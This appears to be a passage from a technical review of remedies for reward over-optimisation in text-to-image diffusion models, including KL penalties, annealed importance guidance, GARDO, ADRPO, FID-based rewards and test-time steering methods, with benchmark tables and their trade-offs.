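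Human votes can also share a bias with the reward. Training a generator on the Arena reward steers it towards images that Arena voters prefer, and a test on Arena then collects votes from much the same group. Such a test can reveal where the reward mispredicts those voters' preferences, but a developer whose users have different tastes needs ratings from those users.

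## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Several remedies reduce the damage from optimising a score, but each takes more computing time, slows learning or lowers the final score. The evidence that they improve the pictures is mostly indirect, because nearly all the tests used other automated scorers. Of the remedies below, only annealed importance guidance and sharpness-aware fine-tuning have human ratings among their main results. D²-Align also had them in the earlier experiments on variety.

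### Staying close to the base model

The standard remedy is a KL penalty on movement away from the base model. The divergence between two generators' finished images is impractical to compute, so Jena and colleagues penalised an upper bound that adds up the differences at each denoising step:

penalty = β · Σₜ |ε_θ(xₜ, c) − ε_base(xₜ, c)|²

Here ε_θ and ε_base are the trained and base networks' noise estimates for the same noisy image xₜ and prompt c, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

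A β that works for one generator can fail on another. Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT, using eight values of β from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced good images at β = 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each run took 32 GPU-hours, so testing all eight values took 256 GPU-hours for one generator and one scorer.

The penalty also slows learning. One experiment in *GARDO* used reinforcement learning to train SD3.5-M to draw the requested number of objects. After 2,000 steps, accuracy had risen from 28% to 77% with no penalty, but only to 56% with β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04. A weaker penalty may give very little protection, as Liu, Li and colleagues found with a weight of 0.001.

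LoRA scaling costs almost nothing. Fine-tuning with LoRA stores its changes separately from the base weights, so a user can multiply them by a factor α between 0 (the base model) and 1 (the fully trained one) when generating images. Jena and colleagues showed that this resembles a penalty on the weights. Suppose the training loss near the trained weights θ* is a quadratic bowl. Adding a bowl of the same shape, a times as steep and centred on the base weights, moves the minimum to

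θ = (θ* + a · θ_base) / (1 + a)

This is LoRA scaling with α = 1/(1 + a). The argument holds only where the loss is bowl-shaped, which is doubtful far from θ*.

KL penalties and LoRA scaling share two weaknesses. They act on every denoising step, although the early steps determine most of the layout. They also pull images back towards the base model's look, even when people prefer the new look.

### Starting with one model and finishing with the other

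Annealed importance guidance (AIG), which Jena and colleagues proposed, uses the base model for the early steps and the trained model for the late ones:

estimate = γ(t) · ε_base + (1 − γ(t)) · ε_θ

The weight γ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. Heavy noise makes different layouts hard to tell apart, because it shrinks the distance between them and blurs each one. The layout therefore forms as the heavy noise is removed, and with AIG the base model determines it. DiverseGRPO supports this design, having found that the first third of the steps accounts for most of the change in variety.

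Jena and colleagues trained both generators on PickScore and on HPS v2, then compared the reward each method reached with how well its images matched the base model's range. One of their measures, spectral distance, compares only the spread of the image features along their main directions:

spectral distance = Σᵢ (λᵢ − λᵢ′)²

Here λᵢ and λᵢ′ are the eigenvalues of the two sets' covariance matrices. Unlike FID, this measure is not affected by an overall shift in style. AIG gave the best trade-off in all four combinations, though by a smaller margin on HPS v2. LoRA scaling tended to do better than the KL penalty on PickScore and worse on HPS v2.

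In the user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. Each screen showed nine images from AIG beside nine from plain DRaFT, for the same prompt and scorer. People favoured AIG for both diversity and quality, and it did no worse on agreement with the prompt. The result held when every participant's votes had equal weight. This is good evidence that AIG improves on unrestrained training. But the participants did not compare AIG with LoRA scaling or a KL penalty, so the evidence for its advantage over those methods, which take less compute or are more common, comes only from automatic measures.

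AIG needs no retraining, and users can adjust γ themselves. It must run both networks at any step where both have weight, which can nearly double the generation time. It also assumes that each of the base model's layouts has a high-scoring picture close to it. Jena and colleagues note that this usually holds for changes of style but may fail when the layout itself is wrong, for example when it has too few objects. They saw little improvement in how well the pictures matched the prompt.

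### Penalising some images more than others

A penalty can vary from image to image. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, relax it for high-scoring images and tighten it for low-scoring ones. If A is an image's score minus the average for its prompt, their method, ADRPO, minimises

A · |v − u|² + (β₀ − A) · |v − v_base|²

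where v is the velocity the flow model predicts, u is the velocity that leads to the sampled image, and v_base is the base model's prediction. The experiments set β₀ to 1 and kept A between −1 and 1. For a single image, the loss is then smallest at

v = v_base + A · (u − v_base)

An image with A = 1 moves the model all the way towards reproducing it, an average image leaves the model at the base prediction, and an image with A = −1 moves the model equally far in the opposite direction.

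The rule is risky when the scorer makes large errors. An exploit has a very high score by definition, so the rule removes the penalty from the images where it is most needed.

Fan and colleagues used ADRPO, a method with an adaptive penalty, to train the 2-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIP scores. The average score rose from 29.27 to 32.97, while diversity, measured with CLIP features, barely changed (5.08 to 5.13). An earlier method with a fixed penalty reached only 31.42, and its diversity fell to 3.86. ImageReward and PickScore scores rose more with ADRPO too. But ADRPO also trains the model away from bad images, whereas the earlier method only gives them less weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive penalty. The reward and the diversity measure both rely on CLIP, so they share its blind spots, and no people rated the images in the main tests.

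GARDO penalises the images whose scores look suspicious. It ranks each image within its batch by the proxy score and by two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, then calculates

suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the proxy − average share it beats on the other two

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 25% on the other scores has a suspicion of 0.70. The KL penalty applies only to the most suspicious images, about a tenth of the batch. In the main tests, the proxy was GenEval or text accuracy, so the rule probably caught ugly images as well as those the proxy had scored wrongly.

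GARDO replaces the base model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the generator whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold or after a set number of steps. It also multiplies each above-average image's advantage by that image's distance from the most similar image in its group, measured with DINOv3 features. An above-average image with an exact duplicate in its group therefore gets zero advantage, and below-average images get no bonus for being unusual.

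The table shows the results of training SD3.5-M on GenEval for 2,000 steps. HPSv3 and PickScore played no part in the training.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
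| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unrestrained training and avoided most of the fall in HPSv3, but the plain KL penalty kept both quality scores higher. Some of that penalty's advantage may come from optimising less, and comparing the methods at equal GenEval scores would show whether it does. GARDO's diversity figure is less convincing because it is computed from the same kind of features that the training rewarded.

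Both GRPO rows leave out the division by the group's spread of scores, a step that can magnify meaningless differences. Omitting it adds no computation but raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.

Replacing the reference model during training removes the fixed limit on drift from the original model. If training shifts the mean of a normal distribution by the same amount before each of ten replacements, the total KL divergence from the original is 100 times the amount allowed between replacements, because divergence grows with the square of the shift. In GARDO's training on text accuracy, the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400. The decline is small, but longer runs would need monitoring.

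### Using several scorers

Averaging several scorers cancels only the errors they don't share. In the earlier example of related scorers, merit and shared error each had a variance of 1 and private error a variance of 2. The average of k such scorers has a correlation with merit of

1 / √(2 + 2/k)

The correlation between the averaged score and an image's true merit is 0.50 with one scorer and 0.63 with four, and it never exceeds 0.71 however many are added. With best-of-16 selection, using four scorers instead of one raises the expected merit of the chosen image from 0.88 to 1.12 standard deviations, and adding more could not raise it above 1.25. Scorers from different families help more than scorers from the same family.

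Running a few small scorers adds little computing time compared with generating the images, but combining them in the reward can slow learning. *GARDO* includes a run whose reward was 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward. The generator learned to render text accurately much more slowly than when GARDO used the aesthetic scorer and ImageReward only to flag suspicious images.

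Neither approach can catch a fault that all the scorers miss. GARDO relies on an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. In Hong and colleagues' artefact test, scorers of both types often chose the flawed picture, so GARDO may miss many warped hands. When developers know what the fault is, a scorer built to detect it, such as ArtifactReward, is a better remedy.

### Why a flat score is harder to exploit

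Training on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of each image removes the advantage of fragile pixel patterns. Suppose an ordinary good picture and all pictures very close to it score 2, while a fragile pattern scores 5 but drops to 1 after a small change. Training on the plain score favours the pattern, but training on the neighbourhood's lowest score favours the ordinary picture.

Kim and Sim estimate that lowest score by taking one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For small ρ,

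lowest nearby score ≈ r(x) − ρ · |∇r(x)|

so the method subtracts a penalty for steepness. They make a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights, and the two together worked better than either alone.

This remedy is limited because a scorer can overrate features that survive small changes to the pixels, such as over-saturated colour, a cartoon style or a repeated face. An image with these features can score highly and keep that score when its pixels change slightly.

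The table shows scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after two kinds of gradient training on HPS v2.

| Training | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, flattened score | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL, flattened score | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

Flattening reversed AlignProp's fall in PickScore. But ReFL without flattening scored higher than AlignProp with flattening on all three measures, so the choice of training method mattered more here. Flattening helped much less with ReFL, which showed no sign of hacking on these scores.

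Seventeen people also compared images made with and without flattening, using SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the flattened version in 57% to 65% of comparisons for appearance and 57% to 68% for agreement with the prompt. Kim and Sim say the study is too small for definite conclusions. The study supports a modest gain in quality, but neither it nor the three scores measured variety.

The method roughly doubles the work in each training step, because the program has to generate and score the image again after changing the weights. It also needs a scorer with usable gradients, so it can't use rule-based rewards such as GenEval.

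### Rewarding the whole set

A reward for a whole set of images can favour variety directly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, used FID as the reward for generators that take an ImageNet class instead of a prompt. FID is normally calculated as a single score over about 50,000 images, so it provides little information about which images helped.

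The method starts with a moderately large set of generated images. At each step, the program replaces a random 1% of the set with new images of the same classes and recalculates FID against real photographs. Every new image receives the negative of that FID as its reward, so training reinforces the batches that gave the lowest FID. From time to time, the program regenerates the whole set with the current model.

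With this reward, the value of an image depends on what the set already contains. If the generated images vary too little along some feature, adding unusual ones improves FID, but once their spread matches that of the photographs, adding more makes it worse. The best possible result is therefore a varied set, not a single picture.

| Training of SiT | FID | Distance in DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
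| None (base model) | 8.30 | 230.4 |
| FID reward, 450 steps | 5.77 | 164.9 |

Training the same model on ImageReward until the reward levelled off raised FID to 34.26 and made the images repetitive, with rainbow patterns. The new method lowered FID, but this is weak evidence that it works, because FID was the reward. The 28% drop in DINOv2 distance is better evidence because that distance uses a different encoder, but it measures similarity to ImageNet photographs, not human preference.

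FID can also be over-optimised. It compares only means and covariances, so a generator can match the mean and spread of a feature that varies smoothly in real photographs by making two kinds of picture, one on each side of the average. The larger practical problem is that FID needs a collection of reference images, which most written prompts don't have. Making images more like photographs would also be wrong for a user who wants a painting.

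### Steering images while they form

Other methods steer the images during sampling without changing the generator's weights. Feynman-Kac (FK) steering denoises several candidates at once. At set steps, it predicts each finished image, gives the prediction a score r, and draws a new group from the current candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(λr). This can copy high-scoring candidates and drop low-scoring ones. The method approximates the tilted distribution that KL-penalised training aims for.

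The copying reduces variety. Suppose four candidates score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. With λ = 10, the highest-scoring candidate has a 93% chance of filling each place in the new group, and if the draws are independent, it fills all four places 75% of the time. Later random noise can separate the copies, but their layouts are already much the same.

DAS, introduced in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combines resampling with the scorer's gradient at every step. Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) tested DAS and FK steering with four candidates per prompt in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*. With SANA as the generator and ImageReward as the score, the average DreamSim distance between the four images fell from 0.71 to 0.25 with FK steering and to 0.02 with DAS, so DAS returned almost the same picture four times.

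DAS is meant to avoid over-optimisation, but it also damaged quality in one setting. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the settings published for that generator, DAS raised the share of images above the base model's median ImageReward from 50% to 84%, but HPSv3 fell from 5.77 to −4.01 and PickScore from 20.48 to 18.29. Neither score fell in the same comparison on FLUX.1-dev.

If a user wants only one picture, it doesn't matter that the other three are copies. A user who wants different images to choose from could run the method four times from fresh noise and keep one image from each run. That should restore much of the variety, but would take about four times as much compute.

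### A minimum score for every image

One way to try to keep the candidates different is to add a diversity bonus to their total score. In the next table, the objective is the sum of four images' scores plus 10 times the average distance between the images.

| Set of four images | Scores | Diversity | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of one good image | 1.2 each | 0.30 | 7.8 |
| Three near-copies and a black square | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, −0.6 | 0.65 | 9.5 |
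| Four different good images | 1.1 each | 0.45 | 8.9 |

The black square is selected because it is so different from the other images. A diversity weight between 2.7 and 7 would select the four good images, but the right range depends on the scores and distances, which vary between prompts. Zhai and colleagues point out that if the objective multiplies reward by λ and diversity by μ, one extra unit of diversity offsets a loss of μ/λ in total reward. A weighted sum therefore never requires any particular image to be good. NegToMe, which pushes candidates apart without using their scores, produced a nearly black image for a prompt about a car.

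Zhai and colleagues' alternative, SatisDive, aims for a minimum score for every image and a minimum diversity for the set. Generating whole sets until one meets both minimums would take many attempts if the sets are large. If half of all images reach the minimum score, about one in 16 sets of four images will meet that requirement, and about one in 65,000 sets of 16 images.

Once an image reaches the minimum, a higher score brings no further benefit. In the earlier example with three kinds of image, a minimum of 0.5 removes the worst kind and leaves the other two at 60% and 40%. The average score is 0.70, with 2.0 effective kinds. The tilted distribution with λ = 2 has almost the same average and 2.7 effective kinds, but 18% of its images are of the worst kind. A minimum score is better when avoiding a bad image matters more than having a wider range.

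SatisDive approximates this target during sampling. It sets a cutoff slightly below the best candidate's predicted score, then uses gradients to improve candidates below the cutoff and to separate those above it. In the second half of sampling, it replaces candidates that still seem unlikely to reach the cutoff with copies of better ones. The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev steered by HPSv3, with four images per prompt.

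| Method | Worst of four, HPSv3 | Above base median | DreamSim distance | PickScore | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 8.60 | 50% | 0.66 | 22.28 | 23 |
| FK steering | 9.54 | 57% | 0.31 | 22.37 | 38 |
| DAS | 10.06 | 61% | 0.06 | 22.38 | 117 |
| SatisDive | 9.39 | 55% | 0.56 | 22.32 | 61 |

SatisDive kept most of the variety and raised the worst image's score about as much as FK steering did. But it didn't enforce the minimum, since 45% of its images scored below the base model's median. PickScore, which none of the methods optimised here, hardly changed for any of them. The comparison has no human ratings, so it is unclear whether a viewer would notice any improvement.

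Most of SatisDive's gain on FLUX came from the copying in its replacement step. Without that step, the worst image scored 8.58 and the DreamSim distance was 0.68, about the same as for ordinary sampling. SatisDive made replacements on 314 of 499 prompts, and the finished pairs had an average distance of only 0.20, so many users would still see two similar pictures. The gradients helped more on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than on FLUX.

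Zhai and colleagues also tested SGI, a method that starts with 128 candidates and discards the weaker ones during sampling until four remain. With its diversity bonus turned off, SGI's worst image scored 9.32, roughly matching SatisDive's worst score, and 59% of its images were above the median. It kept nearly all of the base model's variety, with a DreamSim distance of 0.65. SGI needed 340 passes through the generator per prompt, compared with at most 200 for SatisDive and 112 for ordinary sampling.
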